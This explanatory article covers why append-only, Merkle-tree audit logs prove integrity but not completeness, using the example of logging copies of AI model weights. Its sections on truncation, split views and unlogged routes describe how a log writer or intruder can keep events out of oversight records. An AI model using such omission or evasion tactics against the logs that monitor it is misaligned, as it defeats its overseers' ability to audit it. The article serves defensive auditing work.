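# Append-only logs prove that records were not altered, not that every event was recorded

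## What an audit log is asked to prove

An audit log records events in a computer system in order, so that someone can later work out who did what and when. Many audit logs are append-only, which means programs may add entries at the end but may not edit or delete existing ones. An AI company can keep such a log for its most valuable files, the weights of its models, which are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and knows the model's architecture, the arrangement of calculations that uses them, can run the model.

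Suppose people and programs at an AI company copy a file of model weights eight times in one day. Four copies go to servers that answer customers, two go to a team that tests the model, one goes to a backup, and one goes to a machine that nobody at the company can later identify. That evening, the access log contains entries for only seven of the copies. An outside auditor recomputes every hash, checks every signature and compares the log with the previous night's version. Every check passes, as it should, because nobody has altered the seven entries since they were written.

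The log for that Tuesday has integrity, which the auditor tested and which means that nobody has changed, removed or reordered its entries. It lacks completeness, which the company also needed and which requires an entry for every event of a stated kind in a stated period.

An outsider can verify from a well-built append-only log that its records were not altered, but cannot verify from the log alone that every event was recorded. Browsers largely solve this problem for web certificates (the files used to confirm a website's identity) by rejecting any that lack evidence of logging. Stolen model weights face no such check, because the thief runs them on their own hardware. A company that wants a complete access log therefore has to record each access before handing over the weights, and compare the log with a record that the log's writer does not control.

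### The auditors' version of the problem

Financial auditors face the same difficulty with ledgers, and their standards distinguish occurrence from completeness. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 315 (Revised 2019)* (2019), which covers assessing the risk of errors in a company's accounts, uses "occurrence" to mean that the transactions in the books really happened and belong to the company, and "completeness" to mean that the books contain every transaction they should. The Philippines adopted its text as the Professional Regulatory Board of Accountancy's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 315 (Revised 2019)* (2020). The American standard on audit evidence, PCAOB's *AS 1105*, makes the same distinction.

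Auditors test occurrence and completeness in opposite directions, as the accountancy body ACCA teaches its students. To test occurrence, the auditor picks entries in the sales ledger and traces each one back to an invoice, a dispatch note and a customer's order. An auditor who starts from the ledger would never find a sale missing from it, so to test completeness, the auditor starts with a sample of orders and traces them forward into the ledger.

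In the weights example, the seven log entries can be traced to seven copies. Finding the eighth requires a separate list of copies, and copying a file does not create an independent record, such as an order form, to check the log against. ISA 315 gives a similar example. A telephone company's revenue depends on calls, and evidence of a call "does not exist in a form that is observable". Auditors cannot count the calls themselves, so they typically test the controls that capture calls and pass them to the billing system. Confidence that an access log is complete must likewise come from how the system captures events, because the entries cannot show whether any are missing.

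The auditors' terms do not fit logs perfectly. Occurrence differs from integrity because a log writer can record a copy that never took place, and that false entry can then remain unaltered for years. ISA 315 also uses "integrity of information" as an umbrella term for completeness, accuracy and validity, while cryptographers use "integrity" only for the absence of alteration. Readers need to know which sense a company means when its documents say that its logs "have integrity".

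Whether a log is complete also depends on what counts as an event. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, argues that nobody can check a claim such as "every action is logged" until whoever makes it names the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. To log copies of the weights, the company has to decide whether a backup counts as a copy and whether loading the file into a server's memory does. The count of eight copies on the Tuesday depends on those decisions.

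### Why weights are worth stealing

The American research institute RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts for a study of how to protect model weights. It singled out weights from a company's other secrets because they are the product of the data, algorithms and computing power that training combines at great expense. RAND cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

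A thief who has the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only the model's architecture and hardware to run it. RAND put the cost of running the model below half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The architecture is harder to keep secret than the weights, and the thief may be able to infer it from their structure. These figures describe models that are now old, but the gap between training and running costs still explains the motive for theft. At those prices, the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens.

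Model theft is a safety problem as well as a commercial one. A company that serves a model from its own machines can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. Someone who runs a stolen copy faces none of these controls, which is why RAND treats the theft of highly capable models as a possible matter of national security. The company also can't take a stolen copy back. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one, and arguably two, irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time.

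More recently, eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that, according to three US agencies, six AI firms based in China ran large campaigns to extract capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They used distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation does not take the weights themselves, so the campaigns are not evidence that anyone has stolen these models' weights, but they do show that rivals will go to considerable trouble to approximate what the weights would give them outright.

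An access log records each read, copy or decryption of the weights that a logging component observed. After a theft, the company can learn from the log that a copy exists, and then look for the thief, warn others or change its plans. If the entry is missing, the company loses that chance.

Audit logs vary in what each entry contains. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a common format for events in a model's life, with fields for the time, the system, the person or program that acted, the type of event, the model's identifier and further details. An entry recording that the weights were copied could use the same fields and include the destination in the details.

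### Hashes and signatures

The auditor's checks on the Tuesday rely on two tools. One is a cryptographic hash function, which turns data into a short, fixed-length string called a hash. The common function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a single byte or a file of many gigabytes, and changing one bit of the input gives a radically different result, as IEEE's *Cryptographic Hash Function* explains. NIST, the US standards institute, also requires that, for the functions it approves, it be infeasible to find an input that produces a hash chosen in advance, or two different inputs with the same hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint. If a file's hash matches the one from last week, the file is the same.

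A digital signature relies on a private key, which the signer keeps secret, and a public key, which anyone may have. A program computes the signature from the private key and a hash of the data, and anyone with the public key can check it. A valid signature shows that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bits, but it doesn't show that the bits describe something that happened.

The simplest way to protect a log with hashes is to chain its entries. In the software of Ojewale and colleagues, each entry stores the previous entry's hash, and the program computes the entry's own hash from its contents and that earlier hash. If someone edits the third of Tuesday's seven entries, its hash changes and no longer matches the value stored in the fourth. To hide the edit, they must recompute the hashes from the third entry to the seventh, which is easy for whoever runs the log and holds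 the signing key. Zhao therefore notes that a chain may have been rewritten even if it passes verification, unless an independent party holds a checkpoint, such as an earlier copy of the final hash. Logs built on a Merkle tree, which arranges hashes in branches, allow the same comparison without reading every entry.

Ojewale and colleagues claim only that an auditor who replays such a chain gets a timeline that is complete "relative to the stored log". On the Tuesday, the stored log has seven entries, and the replayed timeline includes all of them.

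All these checks assume that the cryptography is sound. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and said that NIST's newer post-quantum standards are unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, advising people to assume that the problem affects anything that uses RSA or elliptic curves. Most digital signatures in use today rely on one or the other. If the weaknesses do extend to signatures, a forger might be able to sign false entries, which would undermine the log's integrity, but the eighth copy would be missing from the log either way.

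### The parties around a log

The operator of a Merkle-tree log periodically publishes a tree head, a signed hash that commits the log to all its entries at a given size. Other parties then work from the tree heads and the entries.

| Role | What it does | On the Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Event source | Is the system in which the event takes place | The storage server that holds the weights |
| Log writer | Observes the event and writes an entry | The access-control program in front of that server |
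| Log operator | Stores the entries and publishes tree heads | The company's security team |
| Witness | Countersigns each tree head after checking that it extends the last | An independent organisation |
| Monitor | Reads all the entries and looks for suspicious ones | The outside auditor |
| Relying party | Must accept an object before it is useful | Nobody |

The standard example of a relying party is a browser. A website's certificate is useless until browsers accept it, but the thief with the eighth copy can use that copy without anyone's acceptance.

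One company often fills several of these roles. For completeness, the log writer needs the most scrutiny, because witnesses and monitors can examine only what the writer passed on, and the writer receives events only from the sources its designers connected to it. Ojewale and colleagues capture events with small "emitters" that engineers attach to training, deployment and serving software, so a part of the system without an emitter adds no entries to the log. Zhao asks operators to name the writer of every record because how far anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it.

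### Where a missing entry comes from

Sometimes a logging process crashes or a disk fills up, and the copy goes ahead without an entry. A later check can't detect that omission, because the writer never produced the entry. The check will expose the loss of an entry that disappears after a witness has countersigned a tree head covering it, because the log has then lost integrity.

Zhao describes a related case in which a firm's AI agent sends emails that need prior approval. A storage migration has destroyed one hour of the approval server's log, and an email from that hour has no approval in any surviving record. Zhao classes the email as undecidable rather than as a violation, because the approval is absent from the record but that absence "may not be in the world". Similarly, an auditor of weight access should not treat an hour without log entries as proof that no one copied the weights,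 since copying may have gone unrecorded.

An intruder, by contrast, wants the entry to be missing. The intruder can reach the weights by an unlogged route, or disable the logging component before copying them. If anything, hash chains and witnesses give a careful intruder more reason to prevent the entry from being written, because they make it harder to delete afterwards.

The log's writer may also leave an entry out. This is the hardest case for an outsider, who checks the log by the writer's signature. A company that makes a copy it shouldn't can leave it out of the log and sign the rest. In Zhao's formal model, the audited party may omit actions but never invents them.

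In another of Zhao's examples, an agent's signed and chained log passes verification and lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway shows four from the same account. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the account. Zhao invented these records for teaching, so they are not evidence of how often such gaps occur. The gap was found only because the gateway, a separate machine, kept its own count, and even that count did not show who sent the fourth email. The auditor on the Tuesday has no such count, and sees the same seven valid entries whether the logging program crashed, an intruder bypassed it, or the company chose to leave out the eighth copy.

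## How a Merkle-tree log proves that its records were not altered

### Hash chains and their missing last entries

Engineers linked log entries in hash chains before they began arranging them in trees. In *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, Schneier and Kelsey (1999) designed a chain for a machine that keeps its own log, to keep earlier entries protected if an intruder later takes over the machine.

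*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, an earlier version of the paper, describes the method. The machine starts with a secret key that it shares with a trusted server. For each new entry, it adds a link to the hash chain and uses the key to compute a tag over that link. Nobody can produce the tag without the key. The machine then replaces the key with its hash and erases the old key. An intruder who breaks in after the seventh entry finds only the key for the eighth. Nobody can run a good hash function backwards, so the intruder cannot recover the earlier keys or make valid tags for edited versions of the first seven entries.

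Schneier and Kelsey acknowledged that after a break-in, the intruder controls what the machine writes to the log. They also acknowledged that cryptography cannot stop the intruder from deleting old entries, although the trusted server should detect the deletion when the machine next reports to it. Preventing deletion requires hardware that cannot erase, such as a write-once disc or a paper printout.

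The server does not always detect deleted entries, as Ma and Tsudik pointed out in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*. They called the deletion of a run of entries from the end of a log a "truncation attack". If an intruder deletes the last two of Tuesday's seven entries, every link and tag in the remaining five is still correct. The intruder cannot extend the shortened chain, because the machine has erased the key for its sixth entry. But the server cannot distinguish the shortened chain from a complete log of five entries unless it knows how many to expect. Intruders most want to remove the newest entries, since these cover the period just before the break-in.

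If someone deletes the latest entries from a hash chain, the remaining entries still form a valid chain, so checking the chain alone can't reveal the deletion. *BioFirewall* (Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson, 2026) describes software that screens genome-editing plans and logs its decisions in a hash chain. To detect such deletions, its verifier accepts the chain's latest hash and entry count, both of which someone has to store elsewhere.

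Ma and Tsudik proposed combining the tags of all the entries into one running tag and erasing the separate ones, so that an intruder cannot remove the last two entries' contribution from it. This works against an outsider who breaks in, but not against a dishonest operator, who can keep copies of the keys that the machine was supposed to erase.

Crosby and Wallach, in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, assumed that the log's operator might cheat. An AI company that logs access to its own weights is in that position. They also wanted to make checking more efficient. To show that one event is in a chain, the operator has to send every link between that event and the latest one. For a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, this came to about 800 megabytes, compared with about 3 kilobytes for their tree.

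### Building the tree

A Merkle tree hashes the entries, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats this until a single root hash remains. Crosby and Wallach adapted the idea to a log that keeps growing and called the result a history tree. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (RFC 9162), by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, specifies almost the same tree and differs only in how it treats a tree that is not full. They wrote it for web certificates, but the method works for any data, including records of access to weights.

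The specification uses two formulas:

```
leaf hash = HASH(0x00 || entry)
node hash = HASH(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

The symbol || means joining the pieces end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes. When the program splits a list of entries, the number it puts on the left is the largest power of two smaller than the length of the list, and the rest go on the right. It splits seven entries into four and three, and the three into two and one. The number of entries alone determines the shape of the tree, so a verifier can work out the shape without trusting the operator.

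Suppose the log starts on the Tuesday and has seven entries, d0 to d6. Entries d0 to d3 record the copies to the four servers that answer customers, d4 and d5 record the copies to the testing team, and d6 records the backup. The letters below come from a worked example by Laurie and colleagues, which also has seven entries.

```
              root
            /      \
        k              l
      /   \          /   \
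    g       h       i     j
   / \     / \     / \    |
  a   b   c   d   e   f   |
  d0  d1  d2  d3  d4  d5  d6
```

The letters a to f are the leaf hashes of d0 to d5, so d alone means the hash of entry d3, and j is the leaf hash of d6. Each letter higher in the tree is the node hash of the two below it, so g = HASH(0x01 || a || b) and the root is HASH(0x01 || k || l). The operator signs the root hash and the number of entries together to make the tree head.

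The program prefixes an entry with 0x00 and a pair of hashes with 0x01 before hashing, so the same bytes give different results as an entry than as a pair. Without these prefixes, g would be the hash of a and b joined together. A dishonest operator could then claim that the log contains an entry consisting of those joined bytes, whose leaf hash would also be g. The same root hash would fit two different lists of entries.

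Once both places under a node are full, its hash never changes. If the company logs another copy as d7, the program computes a leaf hash for d7, pairs it with j, and recomputes l and the root. The hashes g, h, i and k do not change. Because old hashes remain in new trees, an operator can prove that a longer log extends a shorter one without sending the entries.

### Proving that an entry is present

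An auditor has a copy of d3, perhaps from the team that runs the fourth server, and wants to know whether it is in the log. The auditor also has the tree head for seven entries. The operator sends the inclusion proof [c, g, l], and the auditor's program does the following:

1. It hashes d3 with the leaf prefix, which gives d.
2. It joins c and d, in that order, and hashes them with the node prefix, which gives h.
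3. It joins g and h and hashes them, which gives k.
4. It joins k and l and hashes them, which should give the root. If the result matches the root hash in the tree head, d3 is in the log.

The program uses the entry's position, written in binary, to decide whether each hash in the proof goes on the left or the right. It reads the digits from right to left, putting the next hash on the left for a 1 and on the right for a 0. Position 3 is 011, so c and g go on the left and l goes on the right. A further rule covers entries at the right-hand edge of the tree, some of which have shorter proofs, such as [i, k] for d6.

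If the operator had replaced d3 with a different entry, the tree would have a different root. To convince the auditor that the original d3 was still there, the operator would have to find three hashes that combine with d3 to produce the new root, which is infeasible if the hash function is sound. The auditor can check that d3 is unaltered without seeing the other six entries.

The operator can put the entry's position, the proof and the tree head into one small file. Valsorda builds a directory of public keys this way in *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, and the directory's users check each key they look up without contacting the log again.

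The verifier's program has to hash the item it is about to rely on, and some programs have failed to do so. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22703 Detail*, an entry in the US database of software flaws, someone could get older versions of the signing tool Cosign to accept a log entry that did not refer to the software the user was checking. In August 2026, OSV's *Ignore unrelated, unauthenticated hashes in Lookup in golang.org/x/mod/sumdb* described a similar flaw in tools for the programming language Go, which could let a malicious server get them to accept code that was not in the log. The mathematics of the trees was sound in both cases, but the programs accepted material that it did not cover.

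### Proving that nothing earlier has changed

Suppose the auditor also saved a tree head that morning, when the log had three entries. At that size, d0 and d1 formed the left side of the tree and d2 stood alone on the right, so the saved root was HASH(0x01 || g || c). By evening the log has seven entries and a new root. The operator sends the consistency proof [c, d, g, l], and the auditor's program computes two roots from it:

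```
old root = HASH(0x01 || g || c)

h        = HASH(0x01 || c || d)
k        = HASH(0x01 || g || h)
new root = HASH(0x01 || k || l)
```

The old root must match the morning's tree head, and the new root must match the evening's. Both calculations use the hashes g and c, which together cover the first three entries. If both roots match, the two trees have the same first three entries in the same order.

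Now suppose someone at the company edits d1 at noon to change the destination of the second copy. The edit changes b, and therefore g, k and the evening root. The operator must include a value for g in the proof. With the original g, the auditor reproduces the morning root but not the evening root, and with the edited g, the reverse happens. No value satisfies both comparisons unless the operator can find two inputs with the same hash.

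Swapping d0 and d1 fails in the same way, because the hash of a followed by b differs from the hash of b followed by a. Removing d1 moves every later entry one place to the left and changes nearly every hash in the tree.

Both kinds of proof stay small as the log grows, because doubling the number of entries adds only one level to the tree. In a log of a billion entries, an inclusion proof has at most 30 hashes, which take up 960 bytes if they are 32-byte SHA-256 hashes. A consistency proof has at most 31. An auditor can therefore check a very large log every few minutes.

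The proofs need no signatures, only a sound hash function. If the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 turn out to affect signatures but not hash functions, an auditor who had saved the morning root could still detect the edit to d1. The auditor would have more trouble convincing anyone else, since the operator could say that the morning's tree head was a forgery.

### Someone has to do the checking

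If nobody had saved the morning's tree head, the company could have edited d1 and rebuilt the tree without anyone noticing, just as it could rewrite a chain. This is why Certificate Transparency's *Verifiable data structures*, an introduction to these logs, tells users to keep their own copies of tree heads and advises operators to share them widely.

Crosby and Wallach put this more strongly. If an operator knows that nobody will audit a particular tree head, they can tamper with the events it covers, so the log is by definition not tamper-evident. Crosby and Wallach therefore require whoever submits an event to pass the resulting tree head to an auditor immediately, before the operator can persuade the submitter to help cover something up, and at least one auditor has to be honest.

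Auditors can check only some tree heads, as long as the operator cannot predict which ones. If each tree head has a 5% chance of an audit, an operator who tampers with 100 of them has less than a 1% chance of escaping notice. An operator who tampers only once, to hide a single copy of the weights, has a 95% chance. Random checks therefore suit a log of many small transactions better than a log where one missing or altered entry could be a disaster. Because the proofs are so small, auditors of a weight-access log have little reason to skip any.

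Crosby and Wallach also found a way for auditors to search a log without reading all of it. Whoever submits an event can flag it, for example as a copy that leaves the company's network, and each node in the tree carries a mark if any entry below it is flagged. When an auditor asks for all the flagged entries, the operator sends them and the hashes of the branches it left out. The auditor can check that none of those branches carries the mark. The operator therefore can't hide a flagged entry from the search, although the search finds only events that someone logged and flagged correctly.

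### Shortened logs and split views

An operator can truncate a Merkle-tree log, just as they can truncate a chain. Suppose the company drops d5 and d6 and presents the tree head it signed earlier, when the log had five entries. The inclusion proofs for d0 to d4 are all still valid. If an auditor's last saved tree head covered three entries, the company can also provide a valid consistency proof between that tree head and the five-entry one.

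However, someone who holds the tree head for seven entries can see at once that two are missing and can prove it with the company's signature. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) relies on the same comparison for logs kept by small networked devices. Its verifier keeps old root hashes and the number of entries each one covers.

The protection begins only when a tree head leaves the company. If the company sends one out each midnight, anyone who controls the log can remove an afternoon entry and rebuild the tree before midnight, and no outsider will have evidence of the change. Valsorda set the keyserver to publish tree heads about a second apart when entries are arriving and once a day when there are none, so someone would have about a second to remove a new entry undetected.

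A company can also keep two trees and show them to different people, which cryptographers call a split view. Suppose the fourth copy went to a contractor, and the company wants to hide this from the outside auditor. It shows its own security staff a tree in which d3 names the contractor, shows the auditor a tree in which d3 names an ordinary server, and signs both tree heads. As long as the company extends each tree separately, the staff and the auditor will both keep receiving valid inclusion and consistency proofs.

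Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log can defeat their checks in this way. They leave a defence outside their specification and conclude that users have to treat each log as a trusted third party until someone provides one.

The staff and the auditor could discover the split by comparing tree heads. If two signed tree heads have the same number of entries but different roots, anyone can verify that the company cheated. If the sizes differ, the auditor can ask for a consistency proof between them, which the company won't be able to produce. The company also can't merge the trees later without detection, because only one version of d3 can occupy that position, so it has to keep the two groups from comparing tree heads for as long as the log exists.

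Exchanging tree heads like this is known as gossip. Users of Go can do it with Source Spotter's *Checksum Database Auditor*, an independent service that checks the public log of Go software. A user uploads the latest tree head their computer has received, and the service compares it with its own view of the log. By 15 February 2026, the service had verified the log's first 50,138,204 entries. Gossip depends on people remembering to do it, and a company can make it difficult by limiting who can see its tree heads.

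### What witnesses add

Witnesses build the comparison into publishing a tree head. According to *NovaFabric* (2026), a paper on a system for recording what AI agents do, the designers of Certificate Transparency left gossip to future work, and Syta and colleagues later filled the gap by having independent witnesses sign each tree head before anyone accepts it. The system uses the same defence for its own logs.

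The current public standard is the *Transparency Log Witness Protocol*, which calls tree heads "checkpoints". The operator sends a witness the new tree head, the size of the last one that the witness signed, and a consistency proof between them. The witness checks the operator's signature, confirms that the old size matches its own record, and then verifies the proof. If all three checks pass, it saves the new tree head and returns a timestamped signature, called a cosignature.

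A witness has to compare a new tree with its saved record and update that record in one indivisible step. Otherwise, two requests that arrive together could both pass the check, and the slower one could replace the larger tree on record with the smaller one. The witness could then sign a continuation of the smaller tree that conflicts with the larger one.

A witness stores only one tree head for each log and never needs the entries, so the arrangement is practical for a confidential log. A witness for a log of weight access would learn how many entries there are and when the number grows, but not who copied what.

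Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that one honest witness is enough to show that a log only grows. Ruling out split views takes several. Suppose there are 15 witnesses and everyone rejects tree heads with fewer than 10 cosignatures. Two conflicting tree heads would need 20 cosignatures between them, so at least five witnesses would have to sign both. An honest witness never does that, so the company would need at least five dishonest ones. This assumes that everyone relies on the same 15 witnesses. If the auditor and the security staff relied on separate groups of witnesses, the company could show each group a different tree.

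A cosignature's timestamp helps against a simpler trick, in which the operator shows a monitor an old tree head and hides everything added since. Valsorda forgot to guard against this in the first version of the keyserver's monitoring tool, and checking the timestamps took another 15 lines of code. The protocol's designers are still discussing how to make sure that monitors see the same up-to-date log as everyone else.

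The witness network is still young. Transparency.dev reported that trusted custodians were running 15 ArmoredWitness devices, small machines built for witnessing, but a single team at Google is behind all of them. In April 2026 Google was also running witnesses for testing and staging, and still preparing one for production. The page for IPng's *Certificate Transparency* services described the same situation in June, although IPng had tested its staging witness with 50,000 logs. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* warns users that they have a decent chance of encountering bugs.

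Some log operators have also been slow to adopt witnessing. In *Rekor v2 GA*, its announcement of a new log for software signatures, Sigstore promised that witnessing would follow soon, but it later decided to keep the previous version as its default for the foreseeable future. An AI company that wanted dependable witnesses for an access log today would probably have to recruit some itself, for instance from its auditors, its customers and a government institute.

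Witnesses also don't check what the entries mean. If d5 recorded a copy to an unknown address abroad, every witness would still sign the tree head. The monitor is responsible for noticing that entry. Transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs* warns that people often leave out a necessary check, because after doing a few they can easily believe the log has passed them all.

The table lists the checks, which all assume that the hash function is sound. None of them detects an event that was never recorded.

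| Check | What it proves | What it assumes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaying a hash chain | The stored links fit together | The verifier has the latest hash and the entry count from elsewhere | Without those, truncation or a complete rewrite |
| Inclusion proof | A given entry is in the tree under a given tree head | The program hashes the entry it will rely on | Whether the entry is true, and whether others see the same tree |
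| Consistency proof | A later tree contains all the earlier entries, unchanged and in order | The verifier saved the earlier tree head | Changes made before that tree head, and split views |
| Comparing tree heads | Two people have seen the same log, or the operator has cheated | They can reach each other, and nobody can forge the operator's signature | Views that nobody compares |
| Cosignature from one witness | The log has only grown since the witness last signed | The witness is honest and keeps its record | Split views that involve other witnesses |
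| Cosignatures from a large majority of witnesses | Everyone who requires them sees the same log | Everyone uses the same list, and few witnesses are dishonest | What the entries mean |
| Monitor reading every entry | Whether any entry looks suspicious | The monitor has the full, current log and knows what to look for | False entries that look ordinary |

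## Why those proofs cannot reveal an event that was never recorded

An auditor who ran all those checks on Tuesday's log would still not learn about the eighth copy. Zhao proves that no better check of the same records would help. The proof compares two possible versions of a day, with different events but identical company records.

### Two histories with the same log

In Zhao's model, the audited party (here, the AI company) writes and signs its own records. It may leave out actions but never invents them. Other records may come from independent writers, such as a gateway that another team runs. These writers accurately record whatever passes through them, and the company cannot alter those records.

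The auditor tests a claim about every action in a period, such as "every copy of the weights made on Tuesday went to an approved machine". A fixed rule uses the records to give the claim one of three verdicts: supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao calls a rule sound if it returns "supported" only when the claim is true and "contradicted" only when it is false.

On one possible Tuesday, people and programs made seven copies, all to approved machines, and the access-control program recorded each one. On another, they made the same seven copies and an eighth to an unapproved machine, and the program recorded all but the eighth. The claim is true only of the first Tuesday.

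Entries d0 to d6 are the same for both Tuesdays, so the leaf hashes, the root and every inclusion and consistency proof are the same too. A rule that uses only the log must therefore return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong for the second Tuesday and "contradicted" would be wrong for the first, so a sound rule must return "undecidable" (Zhao's Lemma 1).

Corollary 1 extends this from one day to any log of this kind. Suppose that, whatever happened, one more forbidden action could have taken place without changing any independent record that the rule reads. Then a sound rule can never return "supported", because any records left by a history in which the claim is true could also have been left by one in which it is false. This condition always holds for a rule that reads only the company's own records. According to Corollary 3, signatures, hash chains and independently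 held checkpoints make no difference, since an omitted copy changes none of them.

Likewise, the auditor cannot confirm from the log that it is complete. "Every copy made on Tuesday has an entry" is true of the first history and false of the second, and the log does not show which one took place.

The integrity proofs work because nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash, but this limit has nothing to do with computational difficulty. A stronger hash function or a faster computer would not help an auditor find the eighth copy, because the data would be exactly the same whether or not that copy was made.

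The proof's conclusion depends heavily on the premise that the company could have left a copy out of the log. A company might dispute that premise if the weights could leave only through a gateway run by an independent organisation. The second Tuesday would then add an eighth line to the gateway's record, and the two histories would no longer look alike. Zhao cautions that the corollaries give only necessary conditions, so an independent record is not enough if copies can bypass it.

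Soundness is also a stricter standard than auditors usually apply, because it allows no mistaken verdicts. An auditor who has tested the company's controls may reasonably conclude that an unlogged copy is unlikely, but the evidence for that conclusion comes from those tests, not from the Merkle tree.

### One bad entry can refute a claim that good entries cannot confirm

Suppose d3 records that the fourth copy went to a contractor's laptop, which nobody approved. The claim about approved machines is then false, however many other copies are missing from the log. Seven good entries would not prove the claim true, and neither would any larger number, because each one shows only that its own copy went to an approved machine.

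Zhao's Proposition 1 covers policies that require an approval for each action. To refute a claim that everyone followed such a policy, an auditor needs evidence of one action and an approval log that contains no approval for it. The approval log has to be complete for the relevant period, because otherwise the action may have been approved and the approval may be missing from the log. The company's access log can have gaps without weakening the refutation.

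Refutation also depends on the company never inventing entries. In a real company, an intruder with control of the logging program might add a false entry to incriminate a colleague. The auditor would then need other evidence that the copy took place.

Claims about completeness have the same asymmetry. *Evidence Coverage for Intent-Bound Execution* (Wu and Zhang, 2026) describes how to judge whether an auditor has all the records a system should have produced. One required record that is definitely absent is enough for a verdict of "incomplete", even if much else remains unresolved. A verdict of "complete" requires a justified list of every record that was due, and the auditor can't compile that list from the records that arrived.

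An auditor can sometimes tell from one record that another is missing. In Wu and Zhang's main example, a system asks an identity service to disable an account, and the reporting rules require a record of the final result by a fixed deadline. An auditor who sees the record of the request knows to expect a result, and can see that it is missing once the deadline passes. An AI company could similarly write one entry when a copy starts and another when it finishes. A start entry with no finish entry would suggest a crash or a lost entry, but the log would still not show a copy for which neither entry was written.

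Wu and Zhang also describe an auditor who has every record required for one attempt at an action but no reliable list of attempts. They would call the account of that attempt complete and the account of all attempts unknown. On the Tuesday, the auditor might have the request, the approval and the receipt for the copy in d3 but still not know whether there were seven copies or eight.

Because the proofs cover only recorded events, a careful wrongdoer can hide forbidden copies by keeping them out of the log. Reading the entries is therefore more likely to catch mistakes and careless employees than thieves.

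### Witnesses see only what the company submits

In both versions of Tuesday, the company sends its witnesses the same consistency proof and the same tree head, which covers seven entries. An honest witness signs in both cases. The witness has never seen the storage server, and under the *tlog cosignature* specification, it vouches only for the tree head's consistency by signing.

Sigsum (2022), a project that designs transparency logs, noted on its mailing list that a witness's first cosignature on a log provides almost no information, because the witness has no earlier tree head to compare with it. More witnesses help against split views but not against omissions, since they all receive a tree that never contained the eighth copy.

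Transparency.dev lists four checks for verifying a log: inclusion, growth, a shared view and the content of the entries. All four concern entries that somebody has already submitted.

Publishing the hashes more widely does not remove the limit either. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes software that records the actions of AI agents in a hash chain, groups them into batches called epochs, and publishes a root hash for each epoch on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly. The tests used a log of 10,000 events and four kinds of attack: editing, deleting and reordering entries, and creating conflicting versions of the log. Each attack was tried at ten positions, and the full system detected every one.

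All of those attacks targeted events that the recorder had received. Bindschaedler and colleagues list completeness as an "explicit non-goal" of their design. A verifier can detect the deletion of a whole epoch because the next epoch refers to the missing root. But a verifier cannot tell from the log whether an event within an epoch never reached the recorder, a limit they call "a fundamental boundary of software-based audit".

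### Where an event can drop out

Several steps must occur before an auditor can read that the weights were copied. The table lists them in order, from the storage server to the auditor's screen.

| Step | What normally happens | How the event drops out | What can reveal the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happens | The storage server sends the weights to another machine | The copy takes a route with no logging component | Nothing in the log, only a second record |
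| Observed | The access-control program sees the request and creates a record | The program has a fault, or someone has disabled it | A break in regular status messages, if the whole program stops |
| Queued | The record waits to reach the log operator | A crash or a full disk destroys it | A gap in the numbering, if the program had already numbered the record |
| Committed | The operator adds the record to the tree | The operator accepts the record but leaves it out | A request for an inclusion proof |
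| Published | The operator sends out a tree head that covers the entry | The operator removes the entry first | An earlier tree head that covers the entry, if someone outside has one |
| Read | The auditor downloads the entries | The operator withholds an entry or presents an old tree head | Recomputing the root, or checking the time on a cosignature |

The checks from the previous section cover the last three steps. Crosby and Wallach let whoever submits an event ask for an inclusion proof straight afterwards, which exposes an operator who accepted the event and discarded it. They promise that nobody can hide an event undetected once it has been inserted correctly, but they trust submitters to insert it correctly. That trust suits a log that receives events from many customers. At the AI company, the same organisation owns both the log and the access-control program that submits events to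 it, so it may not want to expose the log's operator.

When reading a log, auditors need to distinguish, as Wu and Zhang do, between a record that a search did not find and one that is absent from everything available to the auditor. A Merkle tree makes the second kind of absence easy to establish. Once the auditor has downloaded seven entries and reproduced the root in a tree head for seven entries, the auditor can be certain that this version of the log has no other entries, including one for an eighth copy, but cannot tell whether such a copy exists.

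Checks on the finished log can neither detect losses at the first three steps nor tell them apart.

### Numbering the entries

Engineers often address this problem by numbering the records. If the auditor receives records 1 to 4 and 6 to 8, number 5 must have existed, and someone has to explain why it is missing.

The positions in a Merkle tree cannot reveal a lost record, because the operator assigns them when adding entries to the tree. If a record is lost in the queue, the next one takes its position. Tuesday's log therefore runs from d0 to d6 without a gap. To reveal a loss, the numbers have to come from a component that handles the event before it is lost.

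*Signed Syslog Messages* (Kelsey, Callas and Clemm, 2010) specifies such a scheme for syslog, a standard way for machines to send log messages over a network. The sending machine numbers its messages and periodically sends a signed block containing the hashes of up to 99 earlier messages and the number of the first one. The receiving machine matches the hashes to the messages it has. If a hash has no matching message, a message went missing on the way, and its number shows where it belonged. The blocks are numbered too, so the receiver can also detect a missing block.

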